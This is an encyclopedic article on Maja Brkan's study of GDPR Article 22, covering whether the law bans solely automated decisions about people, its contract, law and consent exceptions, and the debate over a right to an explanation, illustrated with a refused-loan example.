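# Maja Brkan's "Do Algorithms Rule the World?" on automated decisions under the GDPR

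## The law on automated decisions and the origin of the article, 1995 to 2019

*Do algorithms rule the world?* by Maja Brkan (2019) is a law journal article about decisions that machines make about people without a human judging the case. For example, a bank's software may turn down a loan application, or a recruitment program may reject an applicant. Brkan, who taught EU law at Maastricht University in the Netherlands, asked when EU law permits such decisions and how much the person can find out about the reasons. She mainly examined the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the EU adopted in April 2016 and has applied since May 2018.

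Brkan had largely settled her position a year before the article *Do Algorithms Rule the World?* came out. In the version she presented at a conference in Washington in February 2018, she argued that the GDPR forbids automated decisions by default but allows so many exceptions that the exceptions have become the rule. She also argued that people have a right to the reasons for a decision, a point on which legal scholars disagreed.

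### The rules in the GDPR

The GDPR governs the processing of personal data, which means almost anything an organisation does with information about an identifiable living person. That person is the "data subject". The company or authority that decides why and how to process the data is the "controller", and it has most of the legal duties. When someone applies for a loan, the applicant is the data subject and the bank is the controller.

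"Profiling" is the automated use of personal data to evaluate something about a person. Article 4 of the GDPR lists examples, including performance at work, economic situation, health, interests, reliability and movements. A credit score is a profile in this sense. Granting or refusing a loan based on that score is a decision, which is a separate step with a special rule in the GDPR.

That rule is Article 22 of the GDPR, whose formal title is *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016). In plain words, the article's four paragraphs are these:

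1. A data subject has a right to be spared any decision that rests "solely on automated processing", profiling included, if the decision has legal effects for that person or "similarly significantly affects" them.
2. Paragraph 1 does not apply in three cases. The decision may be necessary for a contract between the person and the controller; an EU or national law may authorise it and lay down suitable safeguards; or the person may have given explicit consent.
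3. In the contract and consent cases the controller must provide the safeguards itself. At a minimum, the person can have a human step in on the controller's side, can put their point of view, and can contest the decision.
4. Even under an exception, the decision may not rest on especially sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnic origin, unless the person has explicitly consented to that use or a law allows it for reasons of substantial public interest. Safeguards must again be in place.

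The minimum safeguards listed in Article 22(3) do not apply to decisions that a law authorises. For those decisions, the legislature chooses the safeguards, and Article 22 requires only that they be suitable.

Lawyers dispute whether paragraph 1 bans such decisions outright or only lets people refuse them. Ireland's regulator, the Data Protection Commission, explains it to the public much as if it were a ban, writing in *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling* that automated processing is permitted "only" under one of the three exceptions.

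Three other provisions require the controller to tell people about automated decisions. Article 13(2)(f) applies when the controller collects data directly from the person, Article 14(2)(g) when it obtains the data elsewhere, and Article 15(1)(h) when the person asks for access to their data. Each requires the controller, at least for the decisions that Article 22 covers, to disclose that automated decision-making exists, to give "meaningful information about the logic involved", and to explain the significance and likely consequences of the processing for the person.

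A controller gives notice under Article 13 when it collects the data, usually before there is any decision to explain, but a person can make an access request after a refusal. The GDPR does not define "the logic involved", which could mean a general description of how a scoring system works or the reasons a particular applicant did not get a loan.

The GDPR mentions an explanation of the decision only in Recital 71. A recital is a numbered paragraph in the preamble of an EU law that guides the interpretation of the articles but is not binding by itself. Recital 71 gives two examples of automated decisions, the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human intervention. Most of the safeguards it lists are also in Article 22(3), namely human intervention, expressing a point of view and challenging the decision. But the recital, as reproduced by DSGVO-Portal,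 also includes a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached after such assessment", which Article 22 does not.

The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, regularly uses recitals to interpret the articles. In a line of cases that Brkan cites, it has also held that nobody can rely on recitals to depart from the articles or to interpret them in a way that clearly contradicts their wording. A right to an explanation that appears only in Recital 71 therefore needs some support in the articles, and most of the later argument is about whether that support exists.

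### How Article 22 came about

The rule descends from Article 15 of the 1995 Data Protection Directive, which was adopted more than twenty years before the GDPR began to apply. Unlike a regulation, a directive works through national laws that each member state has to pass. In 2012 the Council of the EU, in which the national governments sit, set the old article beside the Commission's proposal for a new one, which makes the changes easy to follow.

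The 1995 directive required member states to grant every person the right not to be subject to a decision with legal or significant effects if it rested solely on automated processing "intended to evaluate certain personal aspects". Its examples of these aspects were performance at work, creditworthiness, reliability and conduct. Brkan concludes from them that the drafters had mostly profiling in mind. The directive allowed two exceptions, and consent was not one of them. The first was for contracts, if the person had received what they asked for or had a safeguard, such as a chance to put their point of view. The second was for decisions that a law authorised.

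The article "Measures based on profiling" in the Commission's proposal of January 2012 made this explicit. It kept the test of automated evaluation and added location, health and personal preferences to the examples. It also added consent as a third exception, which allowed considerably more room for automated decisions. But it would have required the controller to tell people that such processing existed and what effects it was likely to have. That duty later moved to the general provisions on information, Articles 13 and 14.

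Parliament adopted a much stricter version on 12 March 2014. The text, which the Council of the EU (2014) circulated to the governments, gave everyone a right to object to profiling and required controllers to tell people about this right "in a highly visible manner". It prohibited profiling that discriminates on grounds such as ethnic origin, religion or sexual orientation. Profiling with legal or similarly significant effects could not rest "solely or predominantly" on automated processing and had to include a human assessment. The person profiled would have had a right to that assessment "and an explanation of the decision reached after such assessment".

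In 2012 the Commission named human intervention as an example of a safeguard for contracts, so Brkan is not quite accurate in crediting Parliament with adding the right to it. Parliament made human assessment compulsory, along with an explanation, in the article itself.

Recital 71 repeats Parliament's phrase word for word, which casts some doubt on what the recital provides for. In Parliament's text, "such assessment" plainly meant the human assessment, so the explanation was to cover the decision a person reached after looking at the case. In the recital, the words follow a mention of human intervention and a right to express a view, and it is no longer obvious what "assessment" refers to. A reader can take the recital to mean an explanation of the machine's decision or, more narrowly, of the outcome of the human review.

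The Council took a different approach to the article. Brkan dates this change to the Council's formal position of April 2016, but the wording had appeared a year earlier in the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2015), a compromise draft from Latvia, which then chaired the Council. The article was now titled "Automated individual decision making". It treated profiling as one form of automated processing among others and no longer included the phrase about evaluating personal aspects. It already contained the three safeguards of the final Article 22(3), which do not include an explanation.

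The footnotes to this draft record what individual governments wanted, and several of the small points have had a long life:

- Poland proposed "predominantly" in place of "solely", which would have brought in decisions where a human plays only a minor part. "Solely" stayed.
- The Czech Republic asked for "similarly" before "significantly affects". The Commission objected that this would lower the standard of protection, but the word is in the final text.
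- Belgium, with French support, suggested the words "at least" before the list of safeguards. Brkan would later argue that these words leave room for a further safeguard, an explanation.
- Germany noted that the article dealt with decisions and not with the making of profiles, and wanted a separate rule on calculating how probable a person's behaviour is. German law already had one. The Court of Justice has since had to deal with the same gap between a score and the decision that follows it.

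The Council adopted its position on 8 April 2016. Parliament approved it six days later without amendment, according to the European Parliament's *Personal data protection* (2016). The right to an explanation stayed in the preamble, which Brkan regards as a compromise between those who wanted the right in the law and those who did not.

Brkan is less sure that the Council's broader wording changed much. She writes that it is hard to think of an automated decision that uses personal data without profiling. Even an automatic tax refund depends on a sort of tax profile. High-frequency trading involves no profile, but it uses no personal data either. Her own paper contains a fairly good counterexample, the speeding ticket issued automatically when a camera records a car above the limit. Issuing it does not require predicting or assessing anything about the driver's character. But her point still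 holds for loans, jobs and insurance, where most of the controversy lies.

Article 22 remains in force in the EU, as Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making* notes. The United Kingdom kept the GDPR in its own law after leaving the EU, but has since replaced Article 22 with four new articles.

### From conference paper to journal article

Brkan worked at the Court of Justice before she wrote about how it might interpret the GDPR. Her CV in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Entry into office of a new member of the General Court* (2021) lists a post as legal assistant there from 2007, then five years as a legal secretary, the Court's term for a judge's legal adviser. She moved to Maastricht in 2013. In 2021 the member states appointed her a judge of the General Court for a term starting on 10 June, and Agence Europe's *Appointment of a judge to EU Court of Justice and seven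 judges* (2025) reported her reappointment until the end of August 2031. She does not sit on the Court of Justice, the higher of the EU's two courts, which has the final say on the GDPR.

Brkan presented the paper on 22 February 2018, three months before the GDPR began to apply, at a conference on the economics and policy of artificial intelligence. The organiser, the Technology Policy Institute, has a summary titled *Do Algorithms Rule the World?*. A 29-page working paper, Brkan (2018), *Do Algorithms Rule the World?*, appeared the same year on SSRN, an online repository, with a slightly shorter subtitle than the journal article's. The *International Journal of Law and Information Technology* published the article online on 11 January 2019, and it appears in volume 27, pages 91 to 121.

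Brkan changed how she put her main claim between the conference version and the journal abstract. In the conference version, she asks whether a "right to explanation" exists and argues that the Court of Justice should interpret the GDPR to give people one. In the abstract, she treats the label as a question of semantics and wants to get past it, arguing instead that the GDPR "obliges the controller to inform the data subject of the reasons". This claim is firmer because it describes a duty controllers already have, while the earlier one was partly advice to a court. It is also harder to dismiss on the grounds that the word "explanation" is missing from the articles. Her position changed less than her wording, since she had already written in 2018 that the data subject must be able to understand the reasons behind a decision.

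In the abstract, Brkan also criticizes the Criminal Matters Directive, the GDPR's companion law for police and criminal justice authorities, because it "worryingly" does not seem to let people learn the reasons for an automated decision about them.

Two parts of the conference version lie outside the main argument and are not mentioned in the abstract. The first is about businesses outside the EU. Brkan explains that, under Article 3(2), the GDPR applies to a company with no EU office if it offers goods or services to people in the EU or monitors their behaviour there. Having a website that people in the EU can open is not enough, but listing prices in a member state's currency, for example, would suggest that the company intends to sell there. An American firm that profiles people in the EU for advertising would therefore have to comply with Article 22, and would have to give them an explanation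 if the Court recognised a right to one.

The limits of the GDPR's territorial scope are unclear. Brkan gave the example of a visitor from Japan who orders a travel guide online to her hotel in Europe. The visitor does not live in the EU, but the GDPR requires only that she be there. Brkan rejected the idea that the GDPR also applies to Europeans in shops abroad. She expected enforcement to be the main difficulty.

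The other part concerns who should answer for an algorithm's mistakes, a question she raises without claiming to settle. For algorithms that go on learning in use, she favours shared responsibility. The developer would answer for the design, and the user, such as a bank, for what the system learns from the data the user gives it. She rejects making the system itself liable, even with an insurance fund behind it, because developers and users could then escape responsibility, and because a machine can have neither intent nor negligence. She also rejects strict liability, meaning liability without fault, because an algorithm is hardly a dangerous product. EU law has since taken the opposite approach for some kinds of harm. Directive (EU) 2024/2853, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, counts software as a product, so its manufacturer must pay for injury, property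 damage or loss of data caused by a defect, even without fault.

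## Which automated decisions Brkan thought the GDPR bans and which it allows, 2018 to 2019

There is a dispute over whether Article 22(1) bans automated decisions or only gives people a right to refuse them. In the 2018 conference version of the paper, Brkan read it as a ban and then worked out what the ban covers. On that reading, a bank may not let its software decide on loans without an exception, even if no customer complains. If the article gave only a right to refuse, the bank could let the software decide until a customer objected.

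### Why she read Article 22 as a ban

Brkan's main argument is that if Article 22(1) took effect only on request, a controller could lawfully take an automated decision about anyone who did not object. That person would also lose the safeguards of Article 22(3), because these apply only under the contract and consent exceptions, and a decision that went ahead because nobody objected would fall under neither. The people who knew least about their rights would therefore be the least protected. It would also be unclear whether an objection stopped the automated decision altogether or only brought in a human.

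Brkan also relied on the structure of Article 22. Paragraph 2 lists the cases in which a solely automated decision is allowed, and the list would serve little purpose if such decisions were allowed in other cases too. Here she followed Mendoza and Bygrave of the University of Oslo, in *The Right Not to Be Subject to Automated Decisions Based on Profiling* (2017). Her *AI-supported Decision-making Under the General Data Protection Regulation* (2017) had already described Article 22 as a provision that "prohibits" solely automated decisions.

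Her last argument is that the GDPR should match Article 11 of the Criminal Matters Directive, which requires member states to prohibit similar decisions by police and criminal justice authorities unless a law authorises them. But the EU adopted both laws on 27 April 2016, and a reader may well think that it meant something different when it wrote of a prohibition in the directive and a right in the GDPR.

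Europe's data protection authorities agreed with Brkan that Article 22 is a ban. Their joint advisory body, the Article 29 Working Party, took this view in its *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017), which it revised on 6 February 2018, sixteen days before Brkan spoke in Washington. The Working Party gave some arguments that she did not use. Under Recital 71, automated decisions "should be allowed" in the three excepted cases, which implies that they are otherwise forbidden. The consent exception would make little sense if Article 22 were a right to object, because nobody can both object and consent to the same processing. Article 22 is in a chapter on the rights of data subjects, but so are Articles 13 and 14, which controllers must obey without being asked. Meyer, in *Did the WP29 misinterpret the GDPR on automated decision-making?*, objected to the draft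 guidelines, arguing that the GDPR itself did not seem to contain such a ban.

### The three conditions of the ban

Brkan read Article 22(1) of the GDPR as banning a decision if it concerns an individual, is based solely on automated processing, and has legal or similarly significant effects. She wanted the first two conditions read broadly and was unsure how to apply the third.

An individual decision is about one natural person. It may be binding, as when an authority grants a visa or picks a taxpayer for an audit, or non-binding, as when a company sends an air traveller advertisements chosen to fit her profile. Brkan's examples of decisions about groups are a police computer's decision to increase monitoring in an area, which affects everyone who lives there, and a seller's decision to charge a particular price to customers in one income bracket. She accepted that the wording of the GDPR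 and the directive seems to leave group decisions out, but she argued that the law should cover them.

Brkan worried that if the ban did not apply to decisions about groups, companies could evade it by sorting people into groups and deciding about those instead. One argument for leaving groups out is that such decisions can rest on anonymised data, to which data protection law does not apply. Brkan replied that removing names is not enough if someone can still identify the people, and that large datasets make identification much easier. She suggested that the Court of Justice could treat a group decision as a bundle of individual decisions, each subject to Article 22. In a footnote, she conceded that grouping people would not always let companies evade the ban, because people in a cluster do not necessarily have similar characteristics.

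The bundle idea works well for prices, since every customer in the income bracket is offered one. It suits policing less well, because when the police send more patrols to a neighbourhood, they decide nothing about any particular resident, and it would be hard to show a significant effect on each of them. Other cases don't need a bundle. Hakkarainen (2021), in *Naming something collective does not make it so*, describes how a credit-scoring algorithm refused credit to a man in Finland because of a combination of features such as his gender, age and place of residence. The country's discrimination tribunal found this unlawful. The algorithm scored him by the groups he belonged to, but the refusal concerned him alone, so it was an individual decision in Brkan's sense.

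Whether a decision is solely automated depends first on whether a human could have intervened. Nobody can intervene when a website calculates a price from the visitor's income and displays it immediately. The answer is less clear when an employee has to approve the result but simply approves whatever the program proposes. Brkan thought the ban should still cover such decisions, because otherwise a controller could escape Article 22 by adding a meaningless approval step. For a decision to fall outside the ban, the employee has to check the result and assess the substance of the case, using the program only as support.

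The regulators' test is similar but somewhat more concrete. The Article 29 Working Party says human oversight must be more than a "token gesture". The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. The test still does not settle how thorough the review must be. It would be hard to classify decisions by an employee who has full authority, spends half a minute on each file and almost always agrees with the program.

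The test also leaves out systems that really do only advise. Davis and Schwemer argue in *Rethinking Decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR* that a recommendation should itself count as a "decision" if it leads to a particular outcome for someone.

Brkan assumed that a decision has legal effects if it is binding and affects a person's legal position or interests, for example when a tax authority calculates someone's tax refund. Under the Criminal Matters Directive, the legal effect must also be adverse. Her examples were police decisions to interrogate someone or seize a phone.

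It is less clear when a decision "similarly significantly affects" someone. Recital 71 settles the cases of online credit and recruitment. Targeted advertising is much harder to classify because people respond to it differently. Brkan found it difficult to see a significant effect on a person who ignores the advertisements Google and Facebook show them, but easier if the person systematically let the advertisements guide what they bought. One could therefore require a causal link between the profiling and the person's behaviour. She noted that this would cover only a few cases of advertising and make each extremely complicated. Her alternative was to ask how the advertising would affect an average consumer.

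The average-consumer test fits better with Brkan's view that Article 22 is a ban. A company has to know whether a ban applies before it acts. It cannot know in advance whether a particular person will buy something, but it can estimate how a typical customer would react. But the people most at risk are often not typical. The Article 29 Working Party gives the example of someone in financial difficulties who regularly sees advertisements for high-interest loans, takes out such loans and gets further into debt. The Working Party preferred to look at the circumstances, including how intrusively the company tracks people and whether it uses what it knows about their vulnerabilities. It did not think that an ordinary fashion advertisement aimed at women aged 25 to 35 in the Brussels region would normally have a significant effect. Personalised prices could have one if they were high enough to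 effectively prevent someone from buying certain goods or services.

### The three exceptions

A decision that meets all three conditions is still lawful if it is "necessary" for entering into or performing a contract. Brkan doubted that this exception would ever apply if courts read "necessary" strictly. A lender has to assess the risk of a loan, but a human could do that. An airline could sell a ticket without a program that sets the price according to the buyer's profile. She therefore proposed reading "necessary" as closer to "enabling". Under that reading, the exception applies to an automated credit check that enables a credit card contract.

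The regulators' guidelines suggest that she gave up on the strict reading too soon. According to the Article 29 Working Party, the controller must show that the automated decision is necessary, and it is not necessary if another effective method intrudes less on privacy. Some decisions can pass this test. The guidelines describe an employer that receives tens of thousands of applications for a job and cannot practically draw up a shortlist unless a machine first removes the irrelevant ones. An employer with forty applicants would presumably fail the test, but Brkan's reading would allow both to automate the sifting, because it helps to bring about a contract in either case. Her reading seems to allow almost any automated check before a contract.

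Brkan's proposal to read "necessary" as "enabling" considerably widens the contract exception, one of the gaps she criticizes. She expected this to be the most important exception for businesses outside the EU, because so many Europeans enter into contracts with them, notably when they use social media. Under her reading, those businesses would rarely have trouble meeting the condition.

Refusals are also a problem, and people need more protection from them than from approvals. In Brkan's example the customer gets the credit card, so the check enabled a contract, but a program that rejects an applicant enables no contract with that person. To cover the rejection, one would have to argue that automated checks enable the bank's lending in general, which is even further from "necessary".

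In her favour, the contract exception comes with the safeguards of Article 22(3), so the customer could still ask for human intervention. Nišević, Sears and colleagues (2022) criticise the exception even as it stands. In *Understanding the legal bases for automated decision-making under the GDPR*, they point out that the words "entering into" seem to permit automated decisions about people who do not yet have a contract with the controller.

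Brkan thought the exception for decisions authorised by law was the most important one within the EU, though her examples are rather modest. The German law that implements the GDPR allows an automated decision on an insurance claim if the insurer grants the claim. This rule is meant for people who claim against the insurer of whoever caused them damage, and so have no contract with that insurer. Private health insurers may also decide automatically when they apply binding rules on payment for medical treatment. Another German law goes further and lets public authorities fully automate administrative decisions.

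Brkan's example from EU law, the Passenger Name Record Directive, hardly needs the exception. The directive lets authorities automatically compare airline passengers' data to find people to examine further for possible involvement in terrorism. But a human has to review each match individually, and if that review is meaningful, the resulting decision is not solely automated.

Article 22 allows a legislature to authorise automated decisions on any subject, as long as it provides suitable safeguards. Public authorities have good reason to want such laws. Brkan mentions that 95% of the Dutch tax authority's decisions were automatic, a figure she got from Professor Sjir Nijssen.

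Brkan was stricter about the third exception, explicit consent. She thought it could be hard to tell whether people had really given explicit consent online, and noted that companies often profile people without their knowledge. Accepting cookies does not mean agreeing to an automated decision based on the resulting profile. Nišević and colleagues add that people may not understand the consequences of an automated decision even after the controller has explained them in clear language.

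### How much of the ban is left

Brkan wrote that Article 22 looks at first like a "forceful fortress" but turns out to be more like "a Swiss cheese with giant holes in it", and she therefore concluded that the exceptions have become the rule. The journal abstract keeps the fortress comparison but refers more moderately to "numerous exceptions". Regulating for Globalization's *The new normal data protection in the era of automation* (2020) also describes the exceptions as so large and open to abuse that they "become the rule". Brkan had no figures on how often controllers rely on each exception, so her claim is about what the law permits, not what companies and authorities do in practice.

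Less than two weeks after Brkan's journal article came out in January 2019, a German foundation published Dreyer and Schulz's *The General Data Protection Regulation and Automated Decision-making* (2019), which asked whether the GDPR could make algorithmic decisions easier to understand and check. They summarized their answer in Völkerrechtsblog's *The GDPR and algorithmic decision-making* (2019). They agreed with Brkan that Article 22 is a prohibition with broad exceptions, though they listed consent first among the exceptions and Brkan listed legislation first. But they also stressed that few decisions meet Article 22's conditions. It doesn't cover systems that only prepare a human decision, even though people often follow a program's recommendation more or less without question.

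The Bertelsmann Stiftung, which published the report, gives two examples of the difference. A decision is fully automated if software rejects job applicants before a recruiter has looked at their documents, but not if a bank employee makes the final decision on a loan with the help of a program.

Dreyer and Schulz identified the more serious weakness. A bank that relies on the contract exception or on consent must still give its customers the safeguards of Article 22(3), but a bank that keeps an employee in the process need not, because Article 22 does not apply to it. Brkan's view of rubber-stamping is therefore more important than she perhaps realised, since it stops a bank from avoiding Article 22 merely by having someone click "approve".

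Brkan hoped that the Court of Justice would extend Article 22 to groups through interpretation. In their Völkerrechtsblog summary, Dreyer and Schulz argued that the GDPR protects individuals and does little about harms to groups or to society, such as discrimination. They wanted regulators to be able to require a risk assessment for every algorithmic decision-making system, including those outside Article 22, and they looked to consumer and competition law for quicker ways to correct faulty systems. Dreyer and Schulz's approach seems safer, because the bundle idea is a poor fit for cases like neighbourhood policing.

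### A refused loan, step by step

Suppose a woman applies for a loan on a bank's website. A program calculates a score from her income, debts and payment history, and a few seconds later she reads there that the bank has refused.

The decision is individual because it is about her application, even if the program learned its scoring from thousands of other borrowers. It is also solely automated, and would still be if an employee confirmed all the day's refusals at once each evening. If the employee instead read her file, listened to her explanation of an old debt and was free to overrule the score, Article 22 would no longer apply, although the rest of the GDPR would. If a separate credit agency had calculated the score, there would also be the question of whether the agency or the bank had made the decision, which later reached the Court of Justice.

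The effect is significant enough, as Recital 71 confirms. On Brkan's reading, the bank therefore needs an exception, whether or not the woman complains.

The bank will probably rely on the contract exception. This works under Brkan's "enabling" test if one accepts that a check can enable a contract even when it ends in a refusal. Under the regulators' test, the bank would have to show that it had no effective and less intrusive way to assess the applicant. An online lender with thousands of applications a day might manage this, but a small local bank probably could not. The German insurance rules don't help a lender, so the bank would otherwise need another law that authorises the decision, or her explicit consent to a decision by the program alone. A click on a cookie banner is not enough for explicit consent. If the program used data about her health, the bank would also have to meet the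 stricter conditions of Article 22(4).

If no exception applies, the refusal is unlawful. If the bank can rely on the contract or on her consent, the refusal may stand for now, but she can contest it under Article 22(3). Contesting it will be difficult if she does not know why she was refused.

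## Brkan's case for a right to the reasons, and the obstacles to it, 2018 to 2020

The woman the bank refused can use the safeguards in Article 22(3) if the bank relied on the contract exception or on her consent. She can have a human intervene, give her point of view and contest the decision. Brkan found practical gaps in all three safeguards in the 2018 conference version of her paper.

Human intervention means that an employee makes the final decision, but a website that sets prices by profile may give customers no way to reach an employee. The GDPR also lets people express their point of view, but does not say what the controller must do about it. Nor does it say who settles the dispute when someone contests a decision, so Brkan asked whether this should be the bank official handling the file, another employee or an independent body.

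Even a willing human reviewer may not help much. In *Slave to the Algorithm?* (2017), Edwards and Veale noted that humans struggle at least as much as machines with decisions that depend on many factors. They mentioned other lawyers' suggestion that people should be able to appeal from a human to a machine if machines become demonstrably fairer.

None of the three safeguards expressly gives the woman a right to know why the bank refused her. When Brkan wrote, there was already a dispute about whether she has that right anyway.

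### The dispute over explanation, 2016 to 2017

The dispute began with a short paper for machine-learning researchers. Goodman and Flaxman (2016), in *European Union regulations on algorithmic decision-making and a "right to explanation"*, wrote that the GDPR would "effectively create" such a right. They inferred it from the safeguards in Article 22 and the duty in Articles 13 and 14 to give meaningful information about the logic involved. In their view, an explanation should at least show how the inputs relate to the prediction, so that people could find out which features matter most, or whether a program is less likely to recommend a loan to someone from a minority. But their legal argument was only a few sentences long, and they did not show why information about a system's logic had to include the reasons for one person's result.

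Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi (2017), in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist*, objected to this step. They distinguished explanations of how a system works from explanations of a specific decision, and ex ante explanations, given before the decision, from ex post ones, given afterwards. Before it decides, a credit-scoring company can describe the types of data it uses and what the score is for, but it can normally tell a customer how it arrived at her score only afterwards. The exception is a simple model that the company has fully disclosed, since she could then work out the result in advance.

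They looked for a right to an ex post explanation of a specific decision in three places and did not find it:

- **Article 22(3)** lists three safeguards, and explanation is not one of them.
- **Articles 13 and 14** require notice when there is usually no decision to explain yet.
- **Article 15** lets people ask after a decision, but in the same words as Articles 13 and 14, including a reference to "envisaged" consequences, which suggests a description of the system in advance. Most member states had also read the equivalent right in the 1995 directive as covering only how the system works.

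Wachter and colleagues concluded that the GDPR gives people a more limited "right to be informed". They conceded that courts might one day treat an explanation as one of the "suitable measures" that Article 22(3) requires.

Edwards and Veale were more open to an ex post explanation under Article 15. They pointed out that Recital 63, which comments on that article, mentions the consequences of processing without the word "envisaged". They mainly doubted whether an explanation would help people much. The claimant in *Google Spain*, for example, wanted Google to remove a link about an old debt and apparently did not care why the link ranked so highly. Most people also lack the time, money and expertise to use an explanation. Edwards and Veale called the belief that such rights put people in control a "transparency fallacy", though they accepted that an explanation could help someone overturn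 a machine's refusal of credit.

### Brkan's five arguments

Brkan argued that the Court of Justice should interpret the GDPR as giving people a right to an ex post explanation. Her main disagreement with Wachter and colleagues was about method. They had examined the provisions separately, while she wanted the Court to read Article 22, in the light of Recital 71, together with the information duties in Articles 13 to 15. The Court had done something similar in *Google Spain* in 2014, when it combined two provisions of the 1995 directive to create the right to be forgotten. The precedent is useful but not a perfect match, because one of those provisions, Article 12(b), already mentioned erasure, while no article of the GDPR mentions an explanation.

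Brkan's second argument, probably her best, is that the right to contest a decision would be an "empty shell" without reasons. She was replying to Wachter and colleagues, who held that a controller meets Article 22(3) by providing the three safeguards it lists, one of which is the right to contest. To object to the substance of a decision, a person needs to know at least what data the program used and roughly why it decided as it did. Otherwise the woman can tell the bank that she disagrees, but she cannot point to a mistake. The argument does not cover decisions authorised by law, the exception Brkan considered most important within the EU, because Article 22(3) does not apply to them. For those decisions, Brkan has to rely on Articles 13 to 15.

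Brkan's third argument is a reply to the objection that Recital 71 is not binding. She thought it too formalistic to dismiss the right for that reason, since the Court may use a recital to resolve an ambiguity. In her view, the lawmakers who kept the explanation in the preamble did not want to abandon it entirely and left the decision to the Court.

The drafting history fits this account only in part. Parliament had put the explanation in the binding text. Wachter and colleagues found that a Council draft of December 2014 moved it to the preamble, and they inferred that lawmakers had deliberately made it non-binding. That seems the more natural reading. If some governments accepted the words only because they would not bind anyone, a court that made them binding would undo the compromise. A recital can also only clarify text that is ambiguous, and Wachter and colleagues saw no ambiguity in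 the list in Article 22(3). The phrase "meaningful information about the logic involved", which the GDPR never defines, is a better candidate. So the recital can support a right that the Court finds in Articles 13 to 15, but it is a weak basis for creating one. Edwards and Veale spoke of "shaky foundations", and their follow-up, *Enslaving the Algorithm* (2018), called the combination of article and recital a "strange mishmash" that does not firmly establish a right to explanation.

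Brkan also argued that an explanation could be added to the three safeguards listed in Article 22(3), because the words "at least" make the list a minimum. Articles 13 to 15 contain the same words, and she thought lawmakers had left both provisions open on purpose. This wording only allows the Court to add an explanation and does not require it to. Wachter and colleagues had also argued that it would be hard to justify fining a company for breaching a duty that nobody had clearly laid down beforehand, an objection Brkan did not answer.

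Finally, Brkan argued that even if there is no general right to an explanation, there should be one for decisions based on sensitive data, such as ethnic origin. Article 22(4) requires suitable safeguards for these decisions without listing any, and Articles 13 to 15 expressly refer to that paragraph. If such data led to a biased decision, a general description of the system would not reveal the bias.

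Goodman and Flaxman illustrate this with a simulated lender whose white and non-white applicants all had a 95% chance of repaying. The program approved a loan only if the data showed, with statistical confidence, that the applicant's chance of repaying was above 90%. When non-white people made up less than 30% of the 500 records, the program refused them because there was too little data about them to reach that confidence. A bank could truthfully say that it lends when it is confident of repayment, and this would sound fair to everyone.

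Edwards and Veale had already noticed a weakness in the fallback. A program can infer ethnic origin from ordinary data, so people may need an explanation to find out that they are entitled to one.

The Court settled the matter only in 2025, in its *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* judgment. According to Loredan's *The Legal Architecture of Explainability by Design* (2026), the judgment "arguably confirmed" a right to explanation.

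Brkan criticized the Criminal Matters Directive for offering little to people who want the reasons for an automated police decision. Recital 38 of the directive mentions an explanation, much as Recital 71 of the GDPR does, but the directive does not require meaningful information about the logic involved. A court trying to establish a right to the reasons by reading provisions together would therefore have little to combine with the recital, even though a police decision can harm a person more than a refused loan.

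### What the bank would have to tell her

Brkan listed four things that an explanation would ideally contain. The table applies them to the refused loan. The figures are invented, and the bank is assumed to use a simple points system.

| Part of the explanation | What the applicant would learn |
|---|---|
| The input data | Income of €2,100 a month, debt repayments of €840 a month, two missed payments in the past year, 14 months in her job |
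| The factors that influenced the decision | Share of income spent on debt, payment history, income, time in the job |
| Their relative importance | The factors are worth up to 40, 30, 20 and 10 points. She received 12, 15, 14 and 6, a total of 47, and needed 60 |
| The reasons in words | "We refused the loan mainly because 40% of your income already goes on debt and you missed two payments." |

If the repayments were really €480, she could spot the error in the input data. From the points, she could see that she lost far more on her debts than on her short time in the job. Brkan did not think it enough for a bank to prove that it fixed its rules in advance and applies them to everyone, because that proof does not tell the applicant why the rules led to her refusal.

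Brkan expected that, in practice, people would receive only the last part, the crucial reasons in words, because of the obstacles to identifying the factors and their importance. This is not entirely convincing. A crucial reason is a factor that mattered a great deal, so a bank that cannot identify the factors cannot honestly write the sentence in the last row. Nor do those obstacles explain why people should not receive the input data. Brkan herself treats the data as indispensable for contesting a decision, and Article 15 gives people access to their personal data in any case.

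### The obstacles in the 2018 version

How much a bank can explain depends partly on its software. Brkan gave the decision tree as an easy case. A tree that screens job applicants might check for the required education, then the required experience, and then a former employer's recommendation. Anyone can follow these steps and see where an applicant failed.

A neural network is much harder to follow. It passes the inputs through layers of connected nodes, and training adjusts the strength of the connections until the predictions fit the examples. Each applicant's result depends on many connections, and usually no single connection corresponds to a reason. Brkan thought it "close to impossible" to explain such a decision, though she saw promise in Quantitative Input Influence, a method that measures how strongly each input affects the output.

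Edwards and Veale were somewhat more hopeful, because an explanation of one result need not cover the whole model. A second, simpler model can imitate the first for cases close to the applicant's and show what she would have to change. But the simpler model leaves out unusual cases, and people with unusual data may be the most likely to receive a strange decision and ask about it. Edwards and Veale knew of no research that had tested this. They also doubted that an explanation would mean much when the inputs, such as how long someone takes to click, mean little to a human.

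The University of Oxford Faculty of Law (2018) quotes European regulators' advice that a company should find "simple ways" to convey the rationale or the criteria behind a decision. The regulators did not ask for a full account of the algorithm. The Faculty adds that a company can follow this advice only if it knows the criteria, so to that extent its algorithm may not be a black box. This makes the company responsible for the technical obstacle. If a bank cannot find out why its program refuses people, an applicant still has her right to information, and the bank cannot lawfully use the program for this purpose.

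Brkan was less worried about the obstacles posed by intellectual property, which she called "paper tigers" in her conclusion. A patent would require its owner to disclose how the invention works, and copyright protects the text of a program but not the ideas behind it. Trade secrets are a more serious obstacle, since a company can keep valuable information secret as long as it takes steps to protect it. But the EU's Trade Secrets Directive makes an exception for protecting a legitimate interest that the law recognises, which could include explaining a decision. A bank can also give its reasons without handing over its source code.

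Experience under the 1995 directive suggests otherwise. Wachter and colleagues reported that trade secrets had considerably limited what people could learn through the directive's right of access. Edwards and Veale saw a little progress in Recital 63 of the GDPR, which says that trade secrets should not lead to a refusal of all information. But Recital 41 of the directive had already said the same, and companies could still withhold much.

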